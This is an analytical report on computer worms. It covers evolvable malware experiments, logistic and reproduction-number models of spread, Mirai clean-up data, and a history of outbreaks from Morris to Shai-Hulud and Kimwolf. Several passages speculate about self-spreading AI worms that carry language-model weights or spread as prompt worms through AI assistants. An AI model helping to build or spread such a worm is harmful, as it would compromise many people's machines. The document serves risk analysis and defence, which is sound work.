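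In *Evolvable Malware*, Noreen, Murtaza and colleagues (2009) experimented with 15 variants of Bagle, a worm that spread by email in 2004. They represented each variant as a list of settings, such as the subject line of its messages and the date on which it stopped working. They then ran a genetic algorithm for 500 generations, which recombined and mutated the lists and kept the offspring that most closely resembled known variants.

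After those 500 generations, offspring scored on average between 0.79 and 0.96 against the variants that had guided selection, where 1 is an exact match. They scored between 0.42 and 0.61 against variants held back as a test. In the largest population, about half of the offspring matched one of the held-back variants. Noreen and colleagues count this as evolution because those variants had not guided selection.

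That seems too generous, because the algorithm chose from a library of settings that covered the whole Bagle family. It could rediscover combinations that human authors had used, but it could not invent a new function. Scoring by resemblance also favours old designs. Noreen and colleagues checked a sample of the offspring with two commercial virus scanners, one of which recognised nearly all of the files it checked and the other about 41 percent. They did not run the offspring, so a file that a scanner missed could have been a new worm or a broken one.

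In other work that year, Noreen, Murtaza and colleagues (2009) generated source code from a set of grammatical rules. A significant proportion of the offspring were valid infectors of COM files, a simple program format from the MS-DOS era. The grammar partly solves the brittleness problem by preventing many changes that would produce nonsense, but the offspring were still simple viruses of a known kind.

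### Could a virus evolve intelligence?

In *Maelstrom*, mutation and selection turn simple malware into something that manipulates events. *TIERRA* gives the basic argument for taking this possibility seriously, which is that evolution is the only process proven to produce intelligence. That was hard to dispute when Ray began, but companies have since produced language models that write working software, and they did so by repeatedly adjusting a network's parameters to reduce its errors, with no population of competing organisms. Still, evolution did produce brains from molecules that could do little except copy themselves.

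Evolution also produced viruses, which are a closer comparison to self-replicating programs. Biological viruses have had an enormous number of generations in which to evolve intelligence, but they are still tiny because their hosts supply almost everything they need. Tierra's parasites also became small by relying on their hosts. *Complex Structures*, a page on Ray's website, explains that selection strongly favours small programs when each gets an equal share of processor time, since a shorter program has fewer instructions to copy.

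Size matters even more on a network, because the program has to be sent from one machine to another. Some of Cohen's experimental viruses took less than 4,000 bytes. Over a connection of ten megabits per second, a program that size takes about three thousandths of a second to send, while a four-gigabyte language model takes nearly an hour. A large program can still spread more successfully if its size lets it enter machines that the small one cannot. But evolution builds large programs gradually, and each addition has to help the program reproduce enough to offset the added size as soon as it appears, so a virus would gain nothing from evolving a tenth of what it needs to understand English.

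Whether programs evolve to be small depends on the rules of the simulation. When Ray changed the rules to give programs processor time in proportion to their length, they evolved to between 400 and 800 instructions. In one run where the rules favoured large programs, they passed 23,000. But two of Ray's populations died out after their programs had become about ten times longer while the mutation rate stayed the same, probably because almost every copy then contained an error.

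Real computers, by contrast, copy files almost perfectly, so a virus would hardly mutate unless someone had built mutation into it. Most of its mutated copies would then fail, and a rival that copied itself exactly would spread faster in the short run. Mutation would be an advantage only if the environment kept changing. Iliopoulos and colleagues expect security software to keep changing the environment in this way, much as Tierra's programs did for one another. This is plausible for small adaptations, but a patch can also wipe out every variant that relies on the same flaw, which could leave none to evolve further.

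Language models change the argument because they can propose edits that are likely to work. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used language models to evolve programs for Core War, the game that had inspired Ray. In each round, the new programs competed against all the earlier winners. Over successive rounds the programs became generally robust, and separate runs converged on similar behaviour. Ray had singled out the game's language as a poor medium for evolution. It appears to have about ten instructions, but he calculated that it has about 100 billion if the numbers attached to each instruction are counted. A model trained on a great deal of code can skip most of the possibilities that random mutation would have to search blindly.

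The programs in that experiment ran only inside a simulated machine and remained short pieces of code for winning a game. The intelligence was in a separate model that did not evolve. So *Digital Red Queen* supports the view that an AI worm could improve its methods over many generations, particularly if its copies inherit notes from earlier copies. It does not support the idea that a simple virus could become intelligent, because the researchers supplied the intelligence at the start.

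A weight-carrying worm might in principle evolve a better model. Neural networks are far less brittle than machine code, and small random changes to their parameters often make little difference. But at three days per generation, in line with Zhou and Freeman's rough estimate, the 31,500 generations that the bacteria needed would take about 260 years. The worm could try to train its model instead of relying on random mutations, but training generally takes far more computing power than inference, and hijacked television boxes can barely run inference.

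An ordinary virus on real computers is therefore very unlikely to evolve intelligence through random mutation. Nobody has proved it impossible, and simulations as small as Tierra can't show what would happen in a population of millions over decades. But anyone who wants an intelligent worm can start from an open-weight model instead of waiting for one to evolve. If the worm's copies could rewrite their own instructions, the drift that Watts described would still occur, because copies whose changes made them spread faster would become more common.

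## Mathematical models of how fast a worm spreads

Much the same equation describes how fast a worm spreads whether it copies itself exactly or changes as it spreads. Epidemiologists had long used the equation for diseases when *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) fitted it to Code Red, a worm that attacked Microsoft web servers in July 2001.

### The logistic model

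Suppose that N machines have the flaw a worm exploits, and that a share *a* of them is already infected. Each infected machine tries network addresses at random. At the start, nearly every vulnerable machine it finds is still clean, and it infects K new ones per hour. Later, a share *a* of its finds already have the worm, so it infects only K·(1 − a) per hour. Since N·a machines are doing this, they add N·a·K·(1 − a)·dt infections in a short time dt. Dividing by N·dt gives the logistic equation:

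da/dt = K·a·(1 − a)

While *a* is small, the worm grows exponentially and doubles every ln(2)/K, or about 0.69/K. Growth slows as clean machines run out.

The time a worm takes to infect half of the vulnerable machines follows from the ratio of infected to clean machines, a/(1 − a), which grows exponentially at rate K for the whole outbreak. The ratio starts at 1/(N − 1), when one machine is infected, and reaches 1 when half are. It therefore grows by a factor of N − 1, which takes ln(N − 1)/K, or very nearly ln(N)/K.

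The time a worm takes to infect half of its target population grows only with the logarithm of the population's size, N. With K fixed, a population a hundred times larger takes only 6.6 more doublings. The logarithm also means that the worm is rare for most of this time. When half the time has passed, it has infected only about √N machines, which is a thousand out of a million.

To simplify their model, Staniford and colleagues assumed that nobody patches or switches off a machine during the outbreak, that every copy works at the same speed, and that each copy picks its targets independently. The last assumption did not hold for Code Red's first version. A bug made every copy work through the same lists of addresses, so new copies mostly retried addresses that older ones had already tried, and the worm spread little. A version without the bug appeared on 19 July and infected more than 359,000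 machines in under 14 hours.

### Three outbreaks

For Code Red, N is about 359,000 and ln(N) is 12.8. Staniford and colleagues estimated K at 1.8 per hour, which puts the halfway point 7.1 hours after the first infection. *Code-Red* (Moore, Shannon and Brown) used 1.6 per hour, which gives 8 hours. But *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) put Code Red's doubling time at 37 minutes. Taken literally, that figure implies a K of about 1.1 per hour and a halfway point at 11.4 hours.

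The 11-hour figure is probably wrong. Moore, Shannon and Brown saw the new version start at about 10:00 UTC, and their fitted curve reaches its halfway point at 16:00. A delay of 11 hours would put the halfway point after 21:00, when the outbreak had nearly run out of targets. I suspect the doubling time was confused with the average time one machine takes to infect another, which is 1/1.6 of an hour, or almost exactly 37 minutes. The doubling time is shorter, about 26 minutes, because the new victims start infecting machines too.

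The same mix-up may affect the figures for Slammer, a worm that hit Microsoft database servers in January 2003. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimates that each infected machine initially infected about seven others per minute, and treats this as equivalent to a doubling time of 8.5 seconds. Seven per minute is one every 8.6 seconds, but it gives a doubling time of 5.9 seconds. With N at 75,000, the halfway point comes after 2.3 minutes if the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, and after 1.6 minutes if K was seven per minute.

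Scanning rates provide a rough check on these values. The internet's standard addressing scheme has about 4.3 billion addresses, so a worm that scans at random should have a K equal to its scanning rate times N, divided by 4.3 billion. The slides *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm* give Code Red about six scans per second, which makes K 1.8 per hour, as Staniford and colleagues found. Moore, Shannon and Brown observed about 11 probes per second, which would make K 3.3 per hour, so the agreement may be partly luck. Slammer averaged about 4,000 scans per second per machine early on, which makes K 4.2 per minute. That is closer to a true doubling time of 8.5 seconds, but 75,000 is a lower bound on N, and a larger N would raise K.

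On either estimate, the logistic model predicts that Slammer would infect 90 percent of its targets in under three minutes. Moore and colleagues report only that it passed 90 percent within ten minutes, and they found that its growth slowed. Code Red had opened a connection to each address and spent most of its time waiting for replies. Slammer fitted into a single 404-byte packet and needed no reply, so an infected machine could send out copies as fast as its connection allowed. Soon many infected machines were competing for capacity on the same links, and some networks failed altogether.

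Total scanning levelled off at about 55 million scans per second after roughly three minutes. At the early rate of 4,000 scans per second per machine, fewer than 14,000 machines could have produced that much traffic, but the worm infected at least 75,000. K therefore fell during the outbreak, whereas the model assumes it is constant. Many sites began to block the worm's traffic within an hour, but despite the slowdown it had already infected almost every machine it could.

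A worm that carried a language model would spread far more slowly, taking days to double by Zhou and Freeman's rough estimate. If we simply assume a doubling time of four days and two million vulnerable devices, about as many as Kimwolf infected, then K is 0.17 per day. Starting from one device, the worm would reach about 1,400 devices by day 42 and half of the two million by day 84. The time to reach half is proportional to the doubling time, so it would be 42 days if the worm doubled every two days and 147 days if it doubled every week. With four-day doubling, a worm released on 10,000 devices at once would need only 31 days.

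| Outbreak | K | Doubling time | Time to half of N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red, K = 1.8 | 1.8 per hour | 23 minutes | 7.1 hours |
| Code Red, K = 1.6 | 1.6 per hour | 26 minutes | 8.0 hours |
| Code Red, 37-minute doubling taken literally | 1.1 per hour | 37 minutes | 11.4 hours |
| Slammer, K = 7 | 7 per minute | 5.9 seconds | 1.6 minutes |
| Slammer, 8.5-second doubling taken literally | 4.9 per minute | 8.5 seconds | 2.3 minutes |
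| Slow AI worm (assumed values) | 0.17 per day | 4 days | 84 days |

Even when the curve fits well, K can reflect more than the number of vulnerable machines. When Code Red became active again on 1 August, Staniford and colleagues found that K had dropped to 0.7 per hour. Since the code had not changed, they inferred that the number of vulnerable machines had fallen to less than 40 percent of its earlier level. Moore, Shannon and claffy checked this more directly in *Code-Red*, the published version of the earlier paper, by testing 10,000 of the originally infected addresses each day. They found that owners had patched only about 32 percent of the machines before the worm returned. They also counted about 275,000 infected addresses on 1 August, 77 percent of the July figure. The lower K probably reflects other changes too, such as internet providers blocking the worm's traffic.

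### Cleaning up infected machines

The logistic model never lets a machine recover. To include recovery, suppose that owners clean infected machines at a rate γ, so that a machine stays infected for 1/γ on average:

da/dt = K·a·(1 − a) − γ·a

Early in the outbreak, each infected machine infects K others per unit of time and stays infected for an average time of 1/γ. It therefore causes an average of K/γ new infections before someone cleans it. This average is the *reproduction number*, R. If R is above 1, the outbreak grows at rate K − γ. If R is below 1, each generation of infections is smaller than the last and the worm dies out, however many vulnerable machines there are.

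If cleaned machines remain vulnerable, a worm with R above 1 settles at a level where new infections balance removals. From then on, a share 1 − 1/R of the vulnerable machines is infected at any time, or half of them when R is 2. If owners also patch the machines they clean, the worm eventually runs out of targets. Patching machines in advance lowers R in proportion to the share patched, so patching just over half of them would stop a worm with an R of 2, while stopping one with an R of 10 would require patching more than 90 percent.

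A worm can also die out early by chance. In the simplest random version of this model, an outbreak that starts on one machine dies out with probability 1/R when R is above 1. A worm with an R of 2 would die out half the time if it started on one machine, but only about once in a thousand times if it started on ten.

To get R below 1, defenders have to clean infected machines, on average, before each one infects another, so a faster worm leaves them less time. They would have had about nine seconds for Slammer and about 33 minutes for Code Red. For the slow AI worm they would have 5.8 days, which is long enough for people to do the work.

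### The Mirai clean-up study

In *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) studied how quickly people clean infected household devices, working with a European internet provider whose customers had devices infected with Mirai. In a randomised trial, the provider quarantined 40 customers, emailed another 40, and told a control group of 43 nothing for 14 days. Quarantined customers could reach only 41 approved websites and saw an improved notice explaining the infection. The researchers then watched for signs of infection, and counted a device as clean only if they saw none for a further 21 days.

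After 14 days, 92 percent of the customers the provider had quarantined were clean, compared with 77 percent of those it had emailed and 74 percent of the control group, which received no notice. The difference between the last two groups was not statistically significant. If devices were cleaned at a constant rate, 92 percent in 14 days would mean a γ of 0.18 per day, just above the slow worm's K of 0.17.

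The table shows the same calculation for the other groups. These include 97 customers whom the provider had quarantined earlier with its standard notice, and 62 customers on its business network who received no notice.

| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Implied γ per day | R for the slow worm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine, improved notice | 40 | 92% | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| Quarantine, standard notice | 97 | 88% | 0.15 | 1.14 |
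| Email | 40 | 77% | 0.10 | 1.65 |
| No notice | 43 | 74% | 0.10 | 1.80 |
| Business network, no notice | 62 | 58% | 0.06 | 2.80 |

R is below 1 in only one group, and the margin means little in a sample of 40. If three more of those customers had failed to clean up, the cleanup rate would have been 85 percent and R would have been about 1.3. In the larger quarantined group, R is above 1.

A constant cleanup rate also fits the results poorly. Half of the customers who got the improved notice had removed the infection within 26 hours, and at that rate almost nobody would still have been infected after 14 days. Most people acted quickly but a few were slow, and they raise R considerably because it depends on the average time a device stays infected. If 92 percent of devices were clean after two days and the other 8 percent after 60, the average would be 6.6 days, which is too long to stop the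 slow worm.

The provider also missed most infections, because the outside service it relied on for reports detected only about a tenth of the infected addresses that the researchers could. If a provider quarantined a tenth of its infected customers and the rest cleaned up at the control group's rate, the overall cleanup rate would be only about 0.10 per day.

Mirai was also unusually easy to remove, because restarting a device clears it from memory. This probably explains much of the recovery in the control group. But a restart doesn't fix the underlying flaw, and in the laboratory most of the vulnerable devices caught Mirai again within an hour. Yet only 5 of the 97 customers in the earlier group reappeared in the data over the next five months, which Çetin and colleagues could not explain. Some customers had disconnected the device, but others had only run a virus scanner on their PC,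 which doesn't remove malware from a camera. The researchers expect lower clean-up rates for malware that survives a restart.

So the comparison with the slow worm is only illustrative, but it suggests that quarantine could be fast enough to help against a worm whose infections take days to double, if providers could detect most of the infected devices. Providers have little financial reason to try, since quarantine costs money and annoys customers.

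### Networks with hubs

Code Red could try any internet address, so every infected machine could in principle reach every vulnerable one. A worm that spreads through email contacts can reach only the people in each victim's address book, and some people have far more contacts than others. In 2001 the physicists Romualdo Pastor-Satorras and Alessandro Vespignani showed that such differences can almost eliminate the threshold below which an outbreak dies out.

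In their model, the worm spreads along each link at one rate, and machines recover at another. The worm can persist if the first rate divided by the second exceeds ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩, where ⟨k⟩ is the average number of links per machine and ⟨k²⟩ is the average of the squared number of links. Squaring gives hubs a lot of weight, which makes sense because a hub is both more likely to catch the worm and able to pass it to more machines.

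In a network of 1,000 machines where 990 have 4 links each and 10 have 400, the average is about 8 links and the threshold is 0.005. If every machine had 8 links, the threshold would be 0.125, 25 times higher. In some large networks, the number of links varies so widely that ⟨k²⟩ keeps growing as the network grows. The threshold then approaches zero, so even a worm that spreads very poorly could survive.

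Real networks are finite, so their thresholds are low but not zero, and a worm just above the threshold infects only a small share of machines. Securing the hubs is an obvious first step for defenders. If the owners of the ten hubs in the example did this, the remaining machines would have at most 4 links each and the threshold would rise to at least 0.25. The result matters little for worms that scan at random, but it is more relevant to prompt worms, since an assistant that handles a large organisation's shared inbox would be a hub.

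### Uniform software

Staniford and colleagues argue that widely used software helps a worm because there are more machines to infect and each random scan is more likely to find one, which raises K. If a million machines running the same program were instead divided equally among ten programs with unrelated flaws, a worm that exploited one flaw could infect only 100,000 machines, and it would take about eight times as long to infect half of its targets. R would also fall to a tenth, so a worm with an R of 5 would instead have an R of 0.5 and die out.

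This argument for diversity is strong but has limits. Each program needs a team to maintain it, and some programs will have a slow team or none at all. The security expert Bruce Schneier told Scripps News that the only way for owners to patch many home routers is to throw them away and buy new ones. Fast scanning also makes small populations worth attacking. Moore and colleagues concluded from Slammer that a similar worm could infect a population of 20,000 machines in under an hour, although people had thought such populations too sparse to be at much risk.

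Diversity helps even less against a worm that can adapt. If the worm can find a different way into each of the ten programs, all million machines are vulnerable again.

### What a language model changes

Adaptation mainly increases N, the number of devices the worm can enter. If the slow AI worm could enter 200 million devices instead of two million, with the same doubling time, it would reach half of them after about 110 days instead of 84. It would therefore need less than four extra weeks to infect a hundred times as many devices. Adaptation could also undermine clean-up by letting the worm back into patched devices.

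For a random scanner, a larger N also means a higher K, because the worm finds targets more quickly. Finding targets faster would help an AI worm less, because it would probably spend most of its time breaking into each device, copying several gigabytes and getting the model to run. Two million hijacked devices also have only as much computing power as about 40 specialised AI chips, according to *Anthropic предупреждает* ("Anthropic warns"), a Russian news article.

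K could be very low on hardware as slow as Anthropic's 15 television boxes, which together produced 0.39 tokens per second. Suppose that capturing a device takes 50,000 tokens of reasoning and commands, a number chosen only for illustration. The boxes would then need a day and a half per device, or about three weeks to capture enough for a second copy of the model. K would be about 0.045 per day and the doubling time about 15 days. Starting from one such set of boxes, the worm would need nearly nine months to reach half of two million vulnerable devices. If it were as easy to remove as Mirai, the clean-up rate in the control group, which received no notice, would be enough to stop it.

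A computer with a good graphics card might produce 20 tokens per second by itself, enough to generate the same 50,000 tokens in about 42 minutes. A worm that ran only on such computers could double in under an hour if nothing else slowed it down, but it would have far fewer machines to infect. It could avoid part of this trade-off by running its model on the powerful machines and using the weaker ones only to send traffic.

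## The record of real worms, 1988 to 2026

Real worms have often stopped for reasons the equations leave out, such as a stop date in the code or a web address that a stranger happened to register. Several also spread much further than their creators intended.

### Morris, Code Red and Slammer

In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released the first worm to spread widely on the internet. It entered Unix computers through flaws in their email and user-lookup programs, and by guessing weak passwords. Each copy checked whether the machine already had the worm. Morris expected administrators to fake a "yes" to keep it out, so he made one copy in seven stay regardless of the answer. That was far too many, and copies piled up until machines could do little but run them. Universities and laboratories disconnected from the network.

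Programmers at Berkeley, MIT and Purdue analyzed the worm and circulated fixes within about a day. The usual figure of 6,000 infected computers is a guess. The programmer Paul Graham, a friend of Morris, has recalled that it came from someone supposing that the internet had about 60,000 computers and that the worm had infected a tenth of them.

Code Red infected 359,000 web servers in July 2001, a month after Microsoft released a patch. The worm defaced some websites. The outbreak ended because its author had programmed every copy to stop spreading on the 20th of the month and flood the White House website with traffic instead. The copies all targeted one numerical address, so the site's operators avoided the flood by moving to another.

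Slammer spread in January 2003 through a flaw that Microsoft had patched six months earlier. It carried no payload, so all the harm came from its traffic. Bank of America's cash machines stopped paying out, an airline cancelled flights, and emergency dispatchers near Seattle switched to pen and paper. Network operators contained the worm by blocking the one kind of traffic it used. Restarting a server removed it, because it existed only in memory, but an unpatched server could be reinfected within minutes.

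### A worm against a worm

In August 2003, someone released a worm called Welchia to remove another worm, Blaster, which was spreading between Windows computers. Haflinger, the hero of *The Shockwave Rider*, destroys a hostile worm the same way. Welchia got in through the same flaw as Blaster, deleted it, downloaded Microsoft's patch, restarted the machine and looked for others. Its author set it to expire at the start of 2004.

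Welchia, a counter-worm meant to remove Blaster, was arguably worse than Blaster itself. Its scanning for vulnerable machines clogged the US Navy's internal network, and the worm took the State Department's visa-checking system offline for hours. Any counter-worm has to find machines at least as fast as the worm it targets, so it puts a similar load on the network. It also changes and restarts computers without their owners' consent, possibly at a bad time, and releasing one is a crime in many countries.

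### Conficker

Conficker appeared in November 2008, about four weeks after Microsoft had patched the Windows flaw it used. It could infect a computer without any action by the user, and later versions also spread on USB sticks. Halstead and Righetti estimate that it infected about ten million machines, giving a Ukrainian criminal group control of them.

Every day, each machine infected with Conficker generated a list of 250 web addresses and checked them for instructions. The criminals had to register only one of these addresses to send instructions. Microsoft, several security firms and the body that oversees internet domain names formed the Conficker Working Group, which tried to register or block all the addresses first. The criminals then released a version that would generate 50,000 addresses a day from 1 April 2009, across more than a hundred national domains, so the group had to get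 registries around the world to cooperate. Newspapers predicted disaster for that date, but almost nothing happened.

The Working Group had made the botnet hard to use, but it had not cut the criminals off completely, because they had given infected machines a way to pass updates directly to one another. A week later the criminals used it to install a spam program and fake antivirus software on some of the machines. In its own review, the group counted keeping the criminals from controlling the botnet as its main success, and its inability to clean the infected machines, millions of which stayed infected, as its main failure.

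Conficker is the closest thing to a test of the catastrophe scenario. Someone controlled millions of computers, including some in hospitals and armed forces, and did very little with them. Halstead and Righetti think the worm had spread so far and attracted so much attention that the criminals feared prosecution if they used it. The criminals also had a commercial reason not to wipe the computers, since a wiped computer can't send spam.

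I think this is good evidence that criminals who want money will avoid wrecking the machines they control, but much weaker evidence that ten million infections are harmless. For the first few months, nobody could reliably have stopped the group from sending out a program that erased disks, so the outcome depended on what a handful of people wanted.

### Mirai

In 2016, Mirai infected cameras, video recorders and routers by trying factory-set passwords. Researchers who tracked it estimated that it infected 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours and about 600,000 at its peak. Three young Americans wrote it, at first mostly to knock rival Minecraft servers offline. They published the source code that September, and other people soon ran their own versions. One attacked the domain-name provider Dyn. Another disrupted internet service for about 900,000 Deutsche Telekom customers by crashing their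 routers, though it failed to infect them.

Several things combined to end Mirai: the FBI caught its creators, internet providers removed it from some customers' devices, and rival versions competed for the same devices. Variants still circulate, because many cheap cameras have passwords that nobody is likely to change.

### WannaCry

Both destructive worms of 2017 relied on EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in Windows file sharing. The US National Security Agency had developed the exploit and kept it secret for years. Microsoft released a patch in March, and in April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit.

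WannaCry appeared on 12 May. It scanned the internet for vulnerable computers, entered them without any action by their users, encrypted their files and demanded a ransom. It reached about 230,000 machines in roughly seven hours. Halstead and Righetti give a doubling time of about 1.2 hours, but at that rate one infected machine would become fewer than 60 in seven hours. Either the worm started on several thousand machines or it spread faster at first.

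In England, the worm disrupted about a third of the National Health Service's hospital trusts, which cancelled thousands of appointments. It reportedly infected 90 percent of the systems at the Spanish telephone company Telefónica. The ransom accounts received only about $250,000. Few victims paid, and the worm's payment system could not match a payment to a particular computer. North Korea, which was apparently responsible, has made far more from targeted thefts, including $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank.

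Before encrypting anything, each copy tried to contact a gibberish web address and shut down if it got an answer. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed the address and registered it for a few dollars, at first only to track the worm. The outbreak then collapsed, though encryption continued slowly on some networks, partly because their firewalls blocked the address. Nobody has explained for certain why the worm's creators included this off switch. Hutchins suspects the worm escaped before they had finished it.

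### NotPetya

NotPetya followed on 27 June. Its creators, whom Western governments identified as Russian military intelligence, hid it in an update for M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program. Inside a network it spread with EternalBlue and with passwords taken from the memory of infected computers. The passwords also let it into patched machines, so a single unpatched computer could expose an entire company. It displayed a ransom demand, but payment could not have recovered the files.

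Halstead and Righetti estimate that the worm caused about 670,000 infections, roughly three quarters of them in Ukraine. It hit 90 percent of the computers at one Ukrainian bank and 70 percent of those at the post office, where staff were already trying to shut systems down. One group of hospitals lost almost every Windows machine. According to a Ukrainian official, the worm disabled a tenth of the country's computers and left half of those beyond repair.

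The shipping company Maersk had M.E.Doc on one computer in its Ukrainian operation, and that was enough to infect its network worldwide. Maersk nearly lost the records it needed to rebuild the network. One copy survived on a server in Ghana that a power cut had knocked offline before the worm arrived.

NotPetya had no kill switch like WannaCry's. Its spread was limited mainly because it wasn't designed to search the internet for new networks. Once it had spread through the networks it entered through M.E.Doc, and those with private links to them, it had few left to infect.

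### What the 2017 worms cost

The estimates of $10 billion for NotPetya and $1 billion for WannaCry come from Halstead and Righetti of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), whose full ranges are $3–10 billion and $1–4 billion. The two worms may be the most expensive cyberattacks so far, but the data behind these figures are poor.

Halstead and Righetti found only one academic estimate of the losses from NotPetya with a published method. Crosignani and colleagues (2023) added up $1.8 billion of losses that eight large companies had reported, and estimated that those companies' customers lost a further $7.3 billion. Some of these losses may have been gains for other firms, since customers who can't buy from one supplier often buy from another. But the study left out governments and every company in Ukraine, where most of the infections were. Halstead and Righetti's rough correction for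 this omission raises the total to about $17 billion.

They also made an estimate from a claim by Ukraine's finance minister that the worm cost 0.5 percent of the country's GDP. Scaling this up by infections and income per person gave only $2.6 billion. The head of Ukraine's cyber police called such figures "rather arbitrary calculations" at the time. Even the number of infections is based on what one anonymous expert saw while helping Ukrainian companies recover.

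The WannaCry estimate is even weaker. Its upper end assumes that each infection cost as much as a NotPetya infection, about $17,000, although WannaCry did less damage to the machines. Its lower end scales up a study that put the cost to English hospitals at about £6 million, while the British government's figure was £92 million. In a footnote, Halstead and Righetti scale both figures by the health service's share of its budget and get a worldwide cost of $4.4 billion to $68 billion. They say they have little confidence in their $1 billion figure.

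Their worst case of around $100 billion needs only small changes to the worms of 2017. WannaCry could have lacked its kill switch, and NotPetya could have used EternalBlue to jump between networks. A worm that used a flaw with no patch would have had still more targets, up to about 400 million computers with older versions of Windows. They tried several ways of putting a price on this:

| Method | Damage |
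|---|---|
| WannaCry keeps doubling for another 2 to 13 hours | $6 billion to $3.9 trillion |
| The whole world loses 0.5 percent of GDP, as Ukraine reportedly did | $408 billion |
| The world replaces 5 percent of its computers at $500 each | $25 billion |
| Insurers' scenarios for a similar worm | $85 billion to $193 billion |

The $25 billion is an arithmetic slip. Five percent of two billion computers is 100 million, which would cost $50 billion to replace.

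Halstead and Righetti discount the largest figures because defenders would have started unplugging machines, and because damage doesn't rise in proportion to infections. A company with a tenth of its computers encrypted may already have shut down. These objections are sensible, but nobody has measured how much they should lower the total. The $100 billion figure is a judgement about which value to choose when different methods give results that vary by a factor of several hundred. It seems more reasonable to me than estimates in the trillions, which assume that nobody would respond to a worm for thirteen hours.

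For a worm released today, they use a range of $10 billion to $150 billion. They suspect that the 2017 worst cases are near the top of that range because security has improved. Microsoft said it knew of no Windows 10 users infected by WannaCry.

### Worms in a software registry

Shai-Hulud, named after the giant sandworms in *Dune*, spreads between software packages on npm, a public registry where JavaScript programmers download ready-made code. A typical project uses hundreds of these packages. When a developer installs an infected one, the worm runs and searches for the credentials that the developer uses to publish on npm. According to The Hacker News (2025), it could use these to add itself to as many as 100 of the developer's most downloaded packages and publish the infected versions.

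The Shai-Hulud worm first appeared in September 2025 and compromised about 180 npm packages, as Hackread's *19,000 Repos Hit* (2025) reports. A second wave that November compromised almost 500, and CyberScoop reports that it exposed more than 26,000 code repositories in less than 24 hours. Another wave began on 11 May 2026, and the next day Akamai, an internet infrastructure company, found what appeared to be the worm's source code publicly available. On 19 May attackers published 639 malicious versions of 323 packages within one hour, according to TechRadar's *Mini Shai-Halud hackers publish over 600 compromised npm packages*. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, attributes both May waves to a group called TeamPCP, but warns that anyone competent could now copy the method.

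Someone soon released a variant. In August, ChainDrop infected more than 400 npm packages according to *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026), and more than 1,300 according to TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*, published the same day. The two billion installs in the first title are the packages' normal monthly traffic, and most of those downloads would have been of clean versions.

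npm usually deletes the infected versions, and developers cancel the stolen credentials. This works quickly, but the next attacker can still use the same method. Woollacott (2026), in *Is Shai-Hulud back?*, reports that the code from May reappeared in four package releases in September, despite npm's new malware scanning. In October, researchers caught an infected package from the company Tensorlake about 11 minutes after publication, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026). At the package's average of 12,000 downloads a week, it would have been downloaded only about 13 times in those 11 minutes. Cancelling credentials has also become riskier, because this version of the malware could erase a victim's personal files if the victim revoked a stolen credential.

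So far the harm has mostly been theft of passwords and keys. But developers' machines often hold the credentials for the systems that run their employers' services, so a few hundred infected developers' machines could do more harm than a million infected cameras.

### Kimwolf

According to Unit 42, the operators of Kimwolf had run a botnet of routers and cameras since August 2024 and moved on to Android TV boxes about a year later. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that Kimwolf had infected more than two million devices, two thirds of them TV boxes with no built-in security. A home router normally shields such boxes from the internet, but Kimwolf reached them by abusing residential proxy services, which sell access to other people's home connections. It therefore depended less than a true worm does on one box infecting the next.

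The count of infected boxes is approximate. In December 2025 the Chinese security company XLab took control of one of the addresses that the boxes reported to. Over three days, 2.7 million internet addresses made contact, with a peak of 1.83 million in one day, according to CyberInsider. The three-day total counts some boxes twice because home connections change address, but it also misses some because XLab could see only part of the botnet.

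Kimwolf's operators launched large floods of traffic against websites. But over 96 percent of their commands turned the infected Android TV boxes into relays whose capacity they could resell, according to ThaiCERT's *New “Kimwolf” Botnet Enslaves Over 1.8 Million Android TVs* (2025). Like Conficker's operators, they preferred to keep their millions of machines working.

Defenders targeted the control servers that December. In February, Unit 42 found a new version that the operators had adapted in response. Patching the boxes would be a more durable fix, but many come from obscure manufacturers that may never issue a patch.

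### From hobbyists to states

Halstead and Righetti use a list of 17 major worms compiled by Tom Johansmeyer, who studies cyber insurance. Thirteen of the worms date from 1999 to 2004. Halstead and Righetti attribute eight of those to individual hackers, but put a question mark beside five of the eight. ILOVEYOU, an email worm written by a student in the Philippines, infected about 50 million computers in 2000. Sasser, written by a German teenager, infected between 500,000 and a million computers in 2004. The only later entries are the Storm Worm (2007) and Conficker, both from criminal groups, and the two state worms of 2017.

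Individuals probably stopped writing worms because it became too hard. Microsoft's new filters made it harder for worms to spread by email, and by 2004 they were catching more than 90 percent of junk mail. Microsoft began publishing patches on a regular schedule in 2003, and the next year it turned on automatic updates and a firewall by default in Windows XP. The share of users with up-to-date systems reportedly rose from 5 percent to 90 percent. By one estimate, ILOVEYOU took one person two weeks, while Halstead and Righetti think WannaCry and NotPetya each took at least a year of work at the skill level of state hackers.

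The hardest part of making a worm that spreads without a click is the exploit, which requires a flaw in very widely used software that gives the worm extensive control over the machine. Halstead and Righetti think such an exploit costs between $100,000 and $10 million to develop, while a hobbyist might spend $1,000 on an attack. North Korea and Russia didn't need to develop EternalBlue for their respective worms, because the Shadow Brokers had already released it for free.

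States have had little reason to release more worms. A worm can spread back to the country that launched it, and using a rare exploit publicly usually exposes it. Criminals have moved to ransomware aimed at chosen companies, which pays better and attracts less police attention.

I think the shift was narrower than Halstead and Righetti describe. Three young men built Mirai, and nobody has tied Kimwolf or Shai-Hulud to a government. Only attacks on updated Windows computers became too hard for amateurs. Small groups can still infect hundreds of thousands of devices with 1990s-style security, and there are now far more of these devices. If language models made good exploits easy to develop, amateurs could attack ordinary computers again, and the years before 2005 suggest that some would try.

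### Fast but brittle

| Worm | Reach | Speed | Was there already a fix? | What ended or limited it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris, 1988 | Perhaps 6,000 computers | Hours | No | Fixes from university programmers |
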